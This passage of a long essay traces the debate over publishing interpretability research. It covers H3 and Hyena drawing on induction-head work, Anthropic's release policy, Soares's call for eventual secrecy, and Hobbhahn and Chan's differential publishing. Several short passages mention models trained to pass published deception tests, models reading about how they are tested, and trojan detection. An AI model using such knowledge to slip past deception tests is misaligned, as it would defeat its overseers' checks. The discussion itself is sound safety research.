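They trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters on the Pile, a large collection of text, and compared them with GPT-Neo models of the same sizes. Both the Pile and GPT-Neo came from EleutherAI, Leahy's old group. At 2.7 billion parameters, the hybrid's perplexity on the Pile (lower is better) was 5.4 and GPT-Neo's was 5.7. At 1.3 billion, the figures were 6.0 and 6.2. In a more controlled test, they trained a hybrid and a transformer, each with 125 million parameters, on the same amounts of text. The hybrid's perplexity was 0.9 lower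 after 5 billion tokens, but only 0.5 lower after 15 billion.

The hybrid also generated text faster than the transformer. With 1.3 billion parameters and a prompt of 512 tokens, it produced 1,980 tokens a second against the transformer's 1,340. With a prompt three times as long, it produced 1,240 against 520, or about 2.4 times as many. For training, Fu and colleagues wrote software called FlashConv, which let state-space models use graphics processors more efficiently. They considered it critical for reaching billions of parameters, and it was not based on research on induction heads.

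H3 performed worse without attention. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, the 125-million-parameter version without attention averaged 40.4% with no examples in the prompt, compared with 50.8% for GPT-Neo and 53.9% for the hybrid. Even the largest hybrid was small by the standards of the leading companies. OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in 2020, had more than 60 times as many parameters. The organisers of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, still chose the H3 paper for an oral presentation in 2023.

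### Hyena removes the last attention layers

As long as a model keeps even two attention layers, part of its cost still grows with $n^2$. Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, set out to remove them. Their layer alternates between two operations:

$$z^1 = v, \qquad z^{n+1}_t = x^n_t \cdot (h^n * z^n)_t$$

The signals $v$ and $x^n$ are projections of the input. The asterisk stands for a convolution, which replaces the value at each position with a weighted sum of that value and earlier ones. The filter $h^n$ sets the weights according to distance. The layer then multiplies the result by $x^n$, which makes the effect of the whole operation depend on the text. GSS corresponds to one round of this procedure and H3 to two, with filters from state-space models. Hyena allows any number of rounds and generates its filters with a small neural network, so a longer filter doesn't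 need more parameters.

Poli and colleagues developed the design on a larger set of artificial tasks, including associative recall, counting and simple arithmetic. Each task took at most a few minutes to run. On associative recall with 131,000 tokens, Hyena got 97.2% right, while the other attention-free designs they tested got at most 2.3%.

On ordinary language, a Hyena model with 355 million parameters needed about 18% less training computation than a transformer of the same size to reach the same perplexity, a figure the team rounded to 20%. In a smaller pair, the Hyena model and the transformer used almost the same amount of computation. These models processed about 2,000 tokens at a time, and at that length comparing tokens is a modest part of a transformer's computation.

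The advantage grew on longer texts. At 8,000 tokens a Hyena layer ran twice as fast as FlashAttention, a highly optimised version of attention, and at 64,000 tokens it ran 100 times as fast, still far less than the 4,000 times in the simple calculation. FlashAttention was faster on shorter texts, up to a length somewhere between about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Graphics processors are very good at the matrix multiplications in attention and much less efficient at Fourier transforms.

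### What the two teams owed to interpretability

Fu and colleagues said that research on the mechanisms of transformers had "informed the design of H3 and our selection of synthetic languages". They cited Olsson and colleagues' argument that the skills in the H3 paper's two tasks account for most in-context learning. In an appendix, they used Anthropic's construction to sketch how two attention layers solve associative recall. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post from September 2023, quoted the appendix's credit to Anthropic, but that passage explains attention, not H3.

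In the Hyena paper, Poli and colleagues described their tasks as grounded in mechanistic interpretability. They also cited Anthropic's paper as evidence that attention uses only a small part of its capacity to compare tokens, which gave them a reason to think a layer needing less computation could replace it. On 7 March 2023, they announced Hyena in a blog post, where they wrote that the work "would not have been possible without" earlier research on long-sequence models (including H3), new ways of defining long convolutions, and "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers".

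Most of the ingredients had other origins, and researchers write sentences like that one to be generous, so it doesn't settle whether they could have reached the design without interpretability. Associative recall came from a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others, published a year before the transformer. Fu and colleagues took their multiplications from linear attention, an earlier attempt to reduce the computation attention needs, and noted that older networks had similar gates. GSS had combined gates with a state-space model, and Hazy Research (2023), the Stanford laboratory behind both designs, said in a history of the work that GSS had inspired H3. Hazy Research also mentioned other groups doing similar work, including Meta, whose Mega model also combined a state-space model with attention, and the developers of RWKV, who were building a language model without attention.

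Researchers could also discover that state-space models were bad at recall by giving them the task and counting wrong answers, without looking inside a transformer. Anthropic contributed the argument that this small skill mattered a great deal in real language models. Without that argument, Fu and colleagues would still have had the task, but less reason to build a layer around it.

The artificial tasks were probably the most useful thing the two teams took from interpretability. Training a language model to test every new idea is slow and expensive, and a rough test that takes minutes can save a designer many failed training runs. Poli and colleagues found that scores on their tests rose and fell with results on real text. The match was imperfect in the H3 paper, where GSS did worse than S4D on both tasks but better on web text.

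Somebody would probably have built something like H3 anyway, and Anthropic's paper probably helped this team do it sooner, though there is no way to tell how much sooner. Models could also read longer texts without the new layers. Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) noted in *The Safari of Deep Signal Processing* that by June 2023 the company MosaicML had extended a transformer to 65,000 tokens, and Anthropic was selling access to a model that could read 100,000.

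### Anthropic's stated policy

On 8 March 2023, the day after the Hyena announcement, Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety*, a long account of its strategy. The document divides the company's research into three areas and explains its attitude to publishing capabilities work.

| Area | Anthropic's description | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Making AI systems better at tasks in general | More efficient language models, better reinforcement learning |
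| Alignment capabilities | New ways to train systems to be helpful, honest and harmless | Learning from human feedback, debate |
| Alignment science | Finding out whether systems are really aligned and whether alignment methods work | Mechanistic interpretability, tests for dangerous behaviour |

Anthropic said it generally did not publish capabilities research, because it didn't want to speed up capabilities progress. It did do such research, which produced the models that its safety teams studied. The company also tried to be careful about demonstrating new abilities, even without publishing how they worked. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. It began deploying Claude when the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

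Anthropic could wait to release Claude until competitors had caught up, and by its own reasoning this would accelerate them less. But a published explanation of in-context learning is available to everyone at once, and the company can't take it back.

The three areas also make the Hyena case awkward. Anthropic gave research that makes language models more efficient as an example of capabilities work, so it would normally have kept Hyena private if its staff had invented it. But Anthropic classed interpretability as alignment science, and in the same document it cited the discovery of a mechanism behind much in-context learning as a sign of progress in interpretability. Poli and colleagues had just named the paper on that mechanism as an inspiration for Hyena.

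### A reader's question and Olah's reply

A reader raised this in the comments on a forum copy of the document. They thought Anthropic was deciding what to publish by whole areas of research, publishing alignment work and withholding capabilities work, and suggested that it make finer distinctions.

The reader's first example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Anthropic counted this as safety research, but the reader believed that much of Claude's usefulness came from it. Anthropic had kept Claude from the public in 2022. The reader thought this suggested that the company had already held back some alignment work for fear of its side effects, and agreed with that choice.

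The reader then suggested that more interpretability research might need to stay private too, and cited Hyena. The reader loosely paraphrased the credit in the announcement and left out the two other kinds of research that Poli and colleagues had thanked, which made interpretability look more decisive than it did in the original sentence. But the reader's main point, that some interpretability research can also serve as theory for capabilities researchers, didn't depend on the wording.

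Olah answered. He had by then moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and was the contact author for the induction-head paper. He thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company considered safe to publish, but he described how it decided. Anthropic weighed each release's expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and did not treat any research area as "blanket safe to publish". It had a formal infohazard review for difficult cases. The reader thanked Olah and was glad that such a procedure existed.

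If Anthropic follows this policy, it can't publish an interpretability paper merely because interpretability is alignment science. Someone has to consider how the paper is likely to affect capabilities, and the company has a formal process for hard cases. Olah's reply also corrected the impression that the three areas decided what the company published.

Olah's answer didn't commit Anthropic to a particular result. He gave no threshold for acceptable risk and no method for estimating it. He didn't say what makes a case difficult, who carries out the review, whether anyone outside the company takes part, or whether the reviewers had ever stopped a paper. He also didn't say whether the induction-head paper had been reviewed. If it had, the reviewers would have had to guess in March 2022 that a university laboratory would use the finding nine months later to design an alternative to attention.

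There is a good reason for some of this silence, since examples of dangerous results would draw attention to them, and a precise list of criteria might do the same. That reason applies less to the procedure. The previous summer, Conjecture had published its rules, including who could veto a release and its plan to require approval from outsiders, without revealing its secrets. Outsiders could at least judge whether those rules sounded sensible, whereas they had to trust that Anthropic did the weighing and did it well.

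Olah's answer also covered only release outside Anthropic, not what the company's own capabilities researchers could read. In April, people began to argue about what Anthropic's incentives would lead it to do with such results.

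## April 2023: Nate Soares argues that successful interpretability should go private

On 3 April 2023, Nate Soares argued in a short LessWrong post, *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, that interpretability researchers would eventually have to stop publishing if their work went well. He said his main aim was to keep that idea open for discussion. Soares had introduced MIRI's private-by-default rule in 2018, but he had also praised interpretability research in public and still supported it. He worried that his praise had obscured a downside.

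### Open now, closed later

The core of the post is one long sentence of guesses, which makes a fairly simple argument when taken apart:

1. Interpretability research is not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities.
2. The field needs to grow, and closing it would hinder growth.
3. If the field succeeds enough to make a real difference to the danger from AI, it will come across serious capabilities improvements before it has made AI safe.
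4. Researchers will therefore need to start working in private before they reach those improvements.

In April 2023, Soares was not asking anyone to stop publishing ordinary results. The first two premises support openness while the field is small and its findings are of little use to industry.

The third premise sets a deadline, but Soares gave little argument for it beyond saying that a better understanding of AI systems could plausibly help people improve them. One reason to expect the order he predicted is that showing a model is safe requires ruling out every dangerous mechanism in it, whereas improving a model may require finding only one inefficient part. In 2019 Olah had made what looks like the opposite prediction. He thought deliberate design was so far behind automated search that interpretability would bring significant returns before it sped up capabilities. Both could be right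 if the field first produces some useful safety tools, then large capabilities gains, and only much later a way to make AI safe.

To get from the third premise to the conclusion, Soares also had to assume that publishing would do more harm than good once the gains were large. He granted that openness could in principle improve humanity's chances even if it brought powerful AI sooner. He suspected that it didn't in practice, but he didn't explain why in the post. His earlier post, *A note about differential technological development*, suggests a reason. He thought a lot of alignment research had to be done in sequence, so extra researchers couldn't make up for lost time. He regarded interpretability as some of the best work that many people could do in small steps. On this view, publishing a finding could help interpretability researchers and still take away time that theorists needed. Neither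 post gives numbers, though one reader of the earlier post asked for them, arguing that almost everything people do has some effect on when AI arrives and that other effects, such as those on AI developers' attitudes, often matter more.

Soares conceded that secrecy would slow research and that open work on capabilities did far more damage than open work on interpretability. He wanted anyone campaigning for secrecy to address capabilities work long before interpretability. He also acknowledged that the choice was not his to make and that researchers would have to weigh the benefits and drawbacks themselves. He called the situation a bind and said he had no good solution.

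### A network bound by a promise

Soares's preferred arrangement was a network of people at different organisations who would share their findings freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities.

MIRI's rule had kept results within one institute, and Conjecture's had relied on lists of named people and groups. Soares wanted to admit people based on what they promised, regardless of their employer. In 2022, porby had complained that independent researchers were missing out because others shared their documents among friends. Soares's approach might have helped them.

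Such a network would have been awkward for researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, whose colleagues were building more powerful models. Members at those companies would have had to hide findings from their colleagues or trust their employer not to use them, and Soares didn't say which. He also didn't say who would admit members or what would happen to someone who broke the promise. Nobody had yet built a network like this, and the post was too short to be a plan for one.

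### Tools get better when many people use them

The fullest defence of openness came from LessWrong user 1a3orn, who thought Soares was treating interpretability as a theoretical subject that one big insight might solve. A closed group might find such an insight without losing much by working in private. But the field also makes software for inspecting and steering models, and 1a3orn argued that technology becomes good because people use it. Cars and guns improved through many small changes, as did the free software libraries for building neural networks, where thousands of people complained, added options or corrected documentation.

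Small improvements compound. If 25 successive changes each make a tool 10% better, the final version is almost eleven times as good as the first ($1.1^{25} \approx 10.8$). A closed network has fewer people to suggest changes and fewer models to try the tool on.

1a3orn expected open tools to advance capabilities as well, but would still rather be, in five years, in a world where capabilities had arrived six months sooner and everyone could easily look inside their models, and did so, than in a world with the extra six months and no such tools.

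The six-month figure was an illustration, and nobody in the discussion tried to estimate the real one. If developers use the tools mainly to raise performance, everyone loses the six months and gets little safety in return. Goodfire's *Intentional design* describes a use close to the one 1a3orn had in mind. The company, which develops interpretability tools, uses them to separate a model into parts with recognisable meanings, predict what a training example would teach it, and intervene so that it learns something else. A developer could use that control to keep a model from learning to deceive, or to teach it a profitable skill.

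Another commenter thought the benefits of sharing still outweighed the dangers, partly because any advance that relied on interpretability should itself be easier to interpret. In a later exchange about 1a3orn's argument, someone objected that people could build an AGI from components they understood without understanding the AGI itself. H3 fits this objection. Its designers could write by hand the weights that let one layer look up a value in a tiny language, but doing so doesn't explain what their 2.7-billion-parameter model learned from the Pile.

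### Who sets the pace if careful people hold back

Another reply to Soares was that if researchers who worry about alignment slow down or stop sharing their work, those who carry on would mostly be people who expect no trouble or who think that more capable AI will automatically be aligned. The least worried teams would then make the fastest progress.

Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) had addressed a similar argument that February. Conjecture argued that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from unaligned AGI should regard speeding up public progress towards AGI as obviously bad. It accepted that there might be exceptions, but said they needed much stronger evidence than people usually offered, and it did not think "others will do it anyway" was strong enough.

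That reply answers someone who wants an excuse to work on capabilities, but it is a weaker answer to the commenter's concern about who ends up leading the field. That concern applies more to people who leave AI research than to people who stay and keep some results private. Researchers who stay but don't publish also lose influence, though more slowly, because newcomers learn the methods of those who publish.

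In October 2023, *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* extended this complaint to the whole alignment community. "Timelines" here means how long it will be until powerful AI arrives. The essay, which quotes both of Soares's 2023 posts on the subject, argues that individuals who withhold their work slow AI development only slightly. It also argues that withholding stops alignment researchers from talking freely to one another and keeps their results from the people who build the most advanced systems. The essay leaves readers to estimate the size of the slowdown, so its comparison is no firmer than Soares's.

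The essay also agrees with Soares's third premise. Working out how to build an aligned general intelligence must involve learning how to build a general intelligence, so promising alignment research will have implications for capabilities. Soares concluded that such research should eventually go private, while the essay concludes that people who avoid any research with such implications will avoid the research most likely to succeed.

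### Going dark, and the rising cost of trial and error

Some commenters thought Soares had understated the problem. One argued that effective alignment research is capabilities research almost by definition, because being able to steer a powerful system is a powerful capability. Suppose researchers wanted to learn how an AI could keep its goals while repeatedly improving itself. They might experiment safely in a small, closed environment, but any technique that worked there would also help someone attempting reckless self-improvement outside it.

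One commenter replied with the most concrete plan in the discussion, proposing that researchers should "go dark once it feels like you're really getting somewhere" and then work only with people who had signed nondisclosure agreements, either legally binding or based on honour. They would need a central list of trusted people and organisations, common rules for messages at different levels of security, and perhaps a forum off the public internet. The commenter accepted that this would make research less efficient, and wanted some organisation to start testing it immediately.

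The first commenter hoped instead that aligned systems would advance faster than unaligned ones. Careful developers would then be ahead, but they would also be leading the development of dangerous technology, and the commenter wanted them to plan for that too.

Another person had doubted that interpretability would do much for capabilities, since most progress seemed to come from trying changes to a network's design and keeping what worked. A conversation with Oliver Habryka and others had made them less doubtful. Each trial costs more as models grow, so developers may start looking elsewhere for ideas, and interpretability is an obvious source.

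The quick artificial tests used to design H3 and Hyena partly support this, since research on induction heads had helped the designers choose those tests. But if such tests continue to take little compute and remain informative, trial and error also remains practical, and developers have less need for a detailed explanation of how large models work.

### The May request

Soares had said that open capabilities research was the bigger problem. On 26 May, in *Request* (2023), he called pushing the frontier of AI capabilities "highly anti-social" and asked those who did it directly and for its own sake to stop. He had drafted the post before that spring's open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, but held it back until the interpretability post was out. He thought humanity had to build AGI eventually, but that everyone would die if humanity built it before understanding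 what it was doing.

He suggested that these researchers could instead work out why modern AI performs so well, preferably in the kind of network he had described in April. This time he gave the promise an end point. Members would keep it until they understood what they were doing.

It was hard to tell what the request covered. A job seeker asked about user-interface work at OpenAI, infrastructure at a less advanced AI company, and a job at a hedge fund that invests in AI. Someone answered that making products with existing models was acceptable, but that support work at a company advancing the frontier was not. Members of a closed network would have had to settle the same questions to know what they were promising.

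Someone else asked about research that advances capabilities only as a by-product. They imagined a project that might bring AI forward by some amount $X$, might take the world a tenth of the way to aligned AGI, and had a 20% chance of gaining time by showing regulators clear evidence of danger. If the project always brought AI forward by $X$ months, a success with regulators would have to gain $5X$ months for the project to break even on average. A smaller gain would be enough if the progress on alignment also had value.

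Soares replied that his request didn't cover such projects. He thought some alignment researchers were making trade-offs that he wouldn't make, but his request was only for people who advanced capabilities on purpose. One reader wondered whom the request applied to, since anyone likely to read the post would consider themselves an exception. Another pointed out that many people openly consider faster AI progress a good thing, and any of them could come across the post.

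#### Can anyone measure the side effects?

The most useful exchange began when a commenter said that safety and capabilities research could not be separated as neatly as Soares hoped. The commenter argued that good interpretability tools would speed up progress by letting developers see what their models were computing, much like the debugging tools that computer graphics programmers rely on.

A second commenter asked for an example of a major advance that interpretability had decisively influenced. They said interpretability had so far had almost no capabilities externalities, and objected to researchers relying on intuition alone to weigh good against harm. Like Hendrycks and Mazeika, they wanted researchers to measure each method's effect on both safety and general performance. The commenter's example of a safety score was success at detecting trojans, hidden triggers that make a model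 misbehave.

A third person said Hyena was probably the standard example. It showed that capabilities researchers were using interpretability, but it didn't fully meet the challenge. Poli and colleagues also credited other research, and they tested it only in models far smaller than the leading ones.

Hyena also shows a gap in the proposed measurements. Anthropic's paper on induction heads would have passed them because it did not change existing models' scores.

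### How would researchers know when to close?

Soares's April argument depends on researchers being able to tell when serious capabilities improvements are near, so that they can go private in time, but he proposed no way to tell.

If interpretability researchers had agreed in 2021 to stop publishing as soon as someone used their results to design a better language model, H3 would have met that condition nine months after the induction-head paper came out. By then, that paper and the work published in the following nine months would already have been public.

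People might not have agreed that it was an alarm. Under Soares's April post, one commenter said they knew of two recent papers from the same laboratory in which interpretability had led to advances in language models, while another said they knew of no case in which it had led to any improvements. Soares wrote the post a little over three months after the H3 paper appeared, and he thought the field was not close to significant capabilities insights.

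The alternative is to judge each result before releasing it, as Olah said Anthropic did. Suppose that publishing a result saves safety researchers $B$ months, and that it has a probability $p$ of giving capabilities researchers an insight that brings powerful AI forward by $H$ months. If a month counts equally on both sides, publishing is worthwhile when

$$p < \frac{B}{H}$$

If publishing has a benefit of one month and a possible harm of twelve, it is worthwhile only when the probability of that harm is below about 8%. Reviewers would have to distinguish a 4% risk from a 16% risk for a use that nobody has thought of yet. Researchers who stop publishing when their work "feels" promising have to make the same forecast, but they don't write it down.

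Soares wanted the field to grow while it was open, but growth makes it harder to go private later. Every new research group has to recognise when to stop publishing and then do so, and leaks become more likely as more people have access. Young researchers also need publications to find jobs. Anyone can keep improving tools that are already public, and if several well-known teams suddenly stopped writing about a subject, competitors might guess that it had become valuable.

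Setting up the network early would help with some of this. Members could agree on rules and practise sharing sensitive results while still publishing most of their work, so they would not have to create an institution in a hurry if they later went private. They would still have to decide which results to keep within the network.

They could also be too cautious. The October essay quotes an insider on MIRI's secrecy. MIRI had feared that its way of thinking would spread through other alignment researchers to OpenAI and speed up capabilities there. Looking back, the insider thought MIRI hadn't had enough evidence for that fear and should have shared more.

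A commenter on the October essay suggested a rule that needs less forecasting. If people must discover an idea on the way to AGI, a researcher can keep it private until someone else publishes it, and only then discuss the safety work that depends on it. However, this delays that safety work until capabilities researchers have the idea too, and it doesn't help with ideas that others might never find. For everything else, the commenter weighed the pros and cons case by case. They found this stressful and expected never to know whether they had decided correctly, but still thought it far better than a blanket policy.

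## April 2023: Hobbhahn and Chan propose matching the audience to the risk

On 21 April 2023, eighteen days after Soares's post, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan published *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* for the same readers. They asked how far findings in the field could advance capabilities faster than alignment, and what a researcher with such a finding should do. Because they thought the answer differed from one result to the next, they proposed "differential publishing", in which researchers first show results with high capabilities potential to a few trusted people, and publish low-risk results widely.

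### Five reasons to publish

Hobbhahn and Chan began with the reasons to publish. They argued that alignment is probably hard enough that many people will have to combine partial solutions, which is difficult if they can't see each other's work. Publication lets newcomers and people with few connections build on results that would otherwise circulate among friends. It also gives researchers and organisations legitimacy with employers and grantmakers. People outside alignment learn about the field from papers at machine-learning conferences. Researchers also check and explain a result more carefully when they expect strangers to read it, and they then get criticism from those readers.

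Hobbhahn and Chan thought interpretability suited academic journals and conferences better than most safety research, because it was less speculative and overlapped with established fields. They concluded that publishing was good as long as it didn't advance capabilities more than alignment, and admitted that this is often hard to predict.

Some of the five reasons require a wider audience than others. A dozen competent colleagues may be enough to catch an error, but a doctoral student needs a publication that a hiring committee will count.

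### Three routes to capabilities gains

Most directly, an attempt to make a network easier to understand could also make it more capable. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no case where this had happened. The closest example they mentioned was Anthropic's work on SoLU, a change to how neurons compute their outputs, which made models somewhat more interpretable with almost no loss in performance.

Hobbhahn and Chan wrote that interpretability can also motivate other people's capabilities research. They gave two recent examples, H3 and Hyena, and said the designers had confirmed that Anthropic's induction-head research was a core motivation.

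The remaining route is faster iteration. Suppose a developer is fine-tuning a model (training it further for a particular purpose) to learn a certain concept. A tool that reliably showed whether the model had learned the concept, or which circuit was responsible, would let the developer drop failed attempts sooner. This help would be hard for outsiders to see, because a company that uses a public tool to debug its models has little reason to write a paper about it. A lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

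Hobbhahn and Chan had another reason not to be reassured by the short list of examples. They expected better tools to help safety and capabilities in proportion. If so, the field may have done little for capabilities only because it was too far behind the leading models to be useful, and that could change once it caught up.

They also considered a more hopeful possibility, close to Olah's 2019 argument. A breakthrough on superposition might make transformers cheaper to run and easier to interpret, which could be better than getting the same gain through scale and trial and error. But they expected other developers to modify the new design by trial and error and lose some of its interpretability.

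#### Training against the test, and other lesser harms

Hobbhahn and Chan listed three further harms, which they thought much less important. The most specific was that if researchers publish a good test for deception, developers may train their models until they pass it. The models might then avoid the forms of deception that the test covers but still be capable of others. Somebody therefore has to keep some tests in reserve to get an accurate idea of how a model will behave after release.

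They also worried a little that fascinating discoveries about neural networks would add to the excitement around AI, though they thought interpretability added much less than new models did and might even draw some people away from capabilities work. Another risk was that future models might read about how they work and how people test them. Developers could filter such material out of the training data, but no filter would catch all of it.

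### A few results matter much more than the rest

Most findings lead to no major advance in alignment or capabilities, while a few have enormous effects. Hobbhahn and Chan gave the original transformer paper as an example of those few. They thought a breakthrough on superposition might be another, since it could greatly improve researchers' understanding of language models and might also lead to an architecture that needs a tenth of the computation.

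In a footnote, Hobbhahn and Chan guessed that an interpretability breakthrough would be less likely to advance capabilities if it were a sparse coding scheme (the approach behind sparse autoencoders) than if it were a fundamental insight that let researchers decode features anywhere in the network.

If a few decisions account for most of the effect, researchers can't learn much from their own record. Suppose, for illustration, that one result in fifty does serious harm. Someone who publishes five results then has a 90% chance of doing no serious harm ($0.98^5 \approx 0.90$), so they would probably have a clean record whatever policy they followed. Hobbhahn and Chan added that five harmless minor papers are little evidence that a major one would be harmless. They applied the same reasoning to benefits, so interpretability's small contribution to alignment up to 2023 did not show that later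 work would contribute little.

Mistakes would also be permanent, because people may have saved a copy of a post before its author deletes it, and someone who remembers the method can rebuild it. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that most people in machine learning either wanted to improve capabilities or had careers that rewarded it, so a larger audience would usually contain a larger share of such readers.

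### How differential publishing works

Hobbhahn and Chan described four ways to release a result, in order of increasing effort and readership:

1. **A private document.** The researcher sends a draft to a small circle of people who would benefit from it and whom they trust to keep it confidential.
2. **LessWrong or the Alignment Forum.** Anyone can read the result, but these sites probably have a higher proportion of readers who care about alignment than any other public venue.
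3. **arXiv.** Academics can now find and cite the work, which they seldom do with a blog post.
4. **A leading conference.** This brings the most academic prestige and a larger, more mixed readership.

Social media can upset this order by bringing a forum post to more people than a conference paper reaches, and the post's author may not be able to predict when this will happen. For example, Neel Nanda's research on grokking, in which a network suddenly learns a general rule long after memorising its training examples, spread widely among academics after his Twitter thread about it went viral.

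Only the private document keeps a result secret. Moving from a forum to arXiv or a conference changes who is likely to notice the result, so it offers the kind of protection that Wentworth had recommended to theorists the year before. A capabilities researcher who already follows the Alignment Forum can read a result posted there even if the author never submits it to a conference.

To choose among the four, a researcher starts out cautious, because publication is irreversible, and asks how many people need to see the result. Hobbhahn and Chan thought most of the direct benefit to alignment came from a fairly small community working on similar topics. They described the other benefits as vaguer, such as building a field, or personal, such as collecting citations. The researcher then weighs how much the result is likely to help alignment against how much it is likely to help capabilities,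 and asks someone more senior if the answer is unclear.

They gave rough risk ratings for three kinds of result. Combined with their general rule, the ratings lead to something like this:

| Result | Likely help to capabilities | Where it would go |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational insight into how networks work | Potentially large, through new architectures or training methods | A few trusted people and organisations first |
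| Detection method, such as probing | Usually smaller | Normally public, at least on a forum or arXiv |
| Another circuit that supports an earlier finding | Very small | Anywhere, including a conference |

Probing means training a small classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether the model is representing some concept. It gives a developer little guidance on building a better network. But researchers might also use probes to detect deception, so the worry about developers training against published tests applies more to probes than to most theory. A team could publish the method and keep private the particular probes it intends to use for an audit.

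Foundational insights and circuits can be hard to tell apart. Anthropic's induction-head paper fits the last row of the table because the circuit was already known from small models. But its broader claim about in-context learning belongs in the first row, and H3's designers used that claim.

#### Who belongs to the private circle?

The proposal relied on researchers sharing drafts privately with people they knew, which Hobbhahn and Chan called the "floating google doc economy." They said it usually left out people new to the field. One commenter with a nearly finished interpretability paper thought it might count as sensitive and offered to send it to "that google doc group" first if someone would provide a link, but there was no single group to link to.

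Hobbhahn and Chan told newcomers not to worry too much. They thought a first project without a mentor was very unlikely to do much harm, and advised anyone with a serious concern to contact a more experienced researcher. A junior researcher thanked them in the comments for remembering people at that stage.

Hobbhahn and Chan gave less guidance to researchers with sensitive results. Each researcher would judge their own work, perhaps after asking a colleague, whereas Conjecture had planned to require approval from outsiders before releasing anything secret. The private stage was supposed to be temporary, but Hobbhahn and Chan didn't say what should happen before a result could move to a wider audience. They offered only preliminary suggestions and didn't estimate how much any particular paper would help either side.

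### Five invited opinions

Hobbhahn and Chan talked to many people about publication and found their opinions too varied to combine, so they included five of those opinions in the post.

A contributor who chose to appear only as Richard wanted to publish almost everything. He thought interpretability papers ranked so low among the dangers that people who objected to them were probably following a moral rule against helping capabilities rather than working out the likely consequences. He was sceptical of making new rules for such complicated decisions, and said that even someone who wanted rules had bigger priorities, such as the effective altruism movement's relationship with AI companies.

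#### Casper: why single out interpretability?

Stephen Casper questioned whether mechanistic interpretability was the right category. He argued that any basic machine learning research can produce insights that make AI more powerful, and that different kinds of interpretability research carry very different risks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which safety researchers had helped develop, was already "changing the world", he wrote, and people were only now asking whether it had been a good idea. By contrast, he thought much mechanistic interpretability might matter little to engineers for either safety or capabilities, especially if powerful AI arrived soon.

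Casper also observed that making a network more interpretable often makes it worse at its task. His examples included techniques that separate a network into modules or force information through a narrow bottleneck. Model editing and some architectures were exceptions. He thought it might be especially important to publish methods that trade performance for interpretability. Such methods offer little to a developer who wants only better performance, but this argument doesn't apply to research that explains an existing network without changing it.

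Casper thought that if a project was too risky to publish, it was often better not to do it at all, because other people might misuse or copy even private work. He acknowledged that helping more cautious developers stay competitive could be good, but he wanted people who did risky research to have no financial stake in its success.

#### Lucius: plan for success

Lucius agreed with Hobbhahn and Chan that interpretability had done little for capabilities because it was still very bad. He thought researchers would probably not know enough to align a model and detect deception until they could write a language model by hand in the programming language C, without any training, that performed about as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. He expected such knowledge to carry a high risk of massive capability gains. He reasoned that developers had found existing architectures mostly by guesswork,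 so there was little reason to think these were close to the best that the available hardware and data allowed.

He wanted the field to prepare for that success. Researchers at different organisations had almost no secure way to discuss a dangerous insight. He suggested starting with stronger norms of secrecy and honour-based nondisclosure agreements if legal agreements and vetting were too much. Setting up these protections later could take time when the field had least to spare.

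Lucius was probably Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher who was still posting results publicly in 2026. In a post that July, he challenged readers to write by hand the weights of a network that memorises sequences efficiently, a much smaller task than reproducing GPT-2.

#### Nanda: choose good projects and stop worrying about indirect effects

Nanda cared more about which projects people chose and what the field admired than about publication. He wanted interpretability to be a large field that valued rigorous understanding, and would be sad if researchers gained status by pushing hard to make models better. He thought that if publishing a result would do more harm than good, its author should probably have worked on something else. This is close to Casper's view, and to what Hendrycks and Mazeika had recommended in 2022. Choosing projects this way requires researchers to foresee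 results even earlier than differential publishing does, which Nanda granted can be difficult.

He still thought authors should ask before publishing whether the result would directly help a capabilities researcher without improving anyone's understanding of models. He didn't want them to trace every indirect effect, such as attracting people who later work on capabilities or discovering a principle that somebody else builds on. He thought such effects were too hard to predict, and that trying would paralyse researchers. He also thought "do no harm" was an unrealistic standard, because a large field would need academics who were excited about capabilities.

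Nanda's question is easier to answer than the one Hobbhahn and Chan asked, partly because it leaves out some of the effects they worried about. He counted induction heads among the direct effects that concerned him, but getting from that paper to H3 took another team's ideas and months of engineering. An author could easily have called the same effect indirect in advance.

He gave examples of how he made the trade-off. He would have been surprised if his grokking research directly helped capabilities. He considered superposition one of the field's biggest open problems and thought solving it was well worth the side effects. He also wanted people to try using interpretability to improve training from human feedback, although this would probably raise capabilities too, because they needed to find out whether the approach worked or only made a model's failures harder to detect.

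#### Soares: a large community that keeps its results to itself

Soares repeated his proposal for a network bound by a promise, this time using the term "research closure", meaning that results are shared only within a trusted group. He wanted this group to be large and thriving, but said it was what he would create if the choice were entirely his and he had "magic coordination powers".

The five contributors disagreed more about what to do next than about the science. Lucius Bushnaq and Nanda both thought the field had achieved little and that real success would help capabilities as well as alignment. Bushnaq concluded that researchers should start building secure channels, and Nanda that they should get better at interpretability and publish what they found. By 2025 Casper, Nanda and Bushnaq had all worked with Sharkey and others on a public survey of the field's unsolved problems.

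### Does publishing help the smaller field more?

The first argument in the comments was that publishing would greatly improve interpretability's relative progress, because so few people worked on it and so many worked on capabilities. The commenter thought Hobbhahn and Chan had listed many small considerations and underrated the main one, whether they wanted people to know about the research. In the commenter's view, only a strong argument that interpretability was especially useful for capabilities would change this conclusion, and the evidence so far didn't support one.

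Suppose there are $S$ interpretability researchers and $C$ capabilities researchers, and publishing a result saves the two groups $s$ and $c$ researcher-years of work. Publication improves interpretability's relative progress when

$$\frac{s}{S} > \frac{c}{C}$$

The table applies this to 100 interpretability researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers. Every number in it is invented.

| Invented case | Saved in interpretability | Share of the field's yearly work | Saved in capabilities | Share of the field's yearly work |
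|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few capabilities specialists use the result | 1 researcher-year | 1% | 10 researcher-years | 0.1% |
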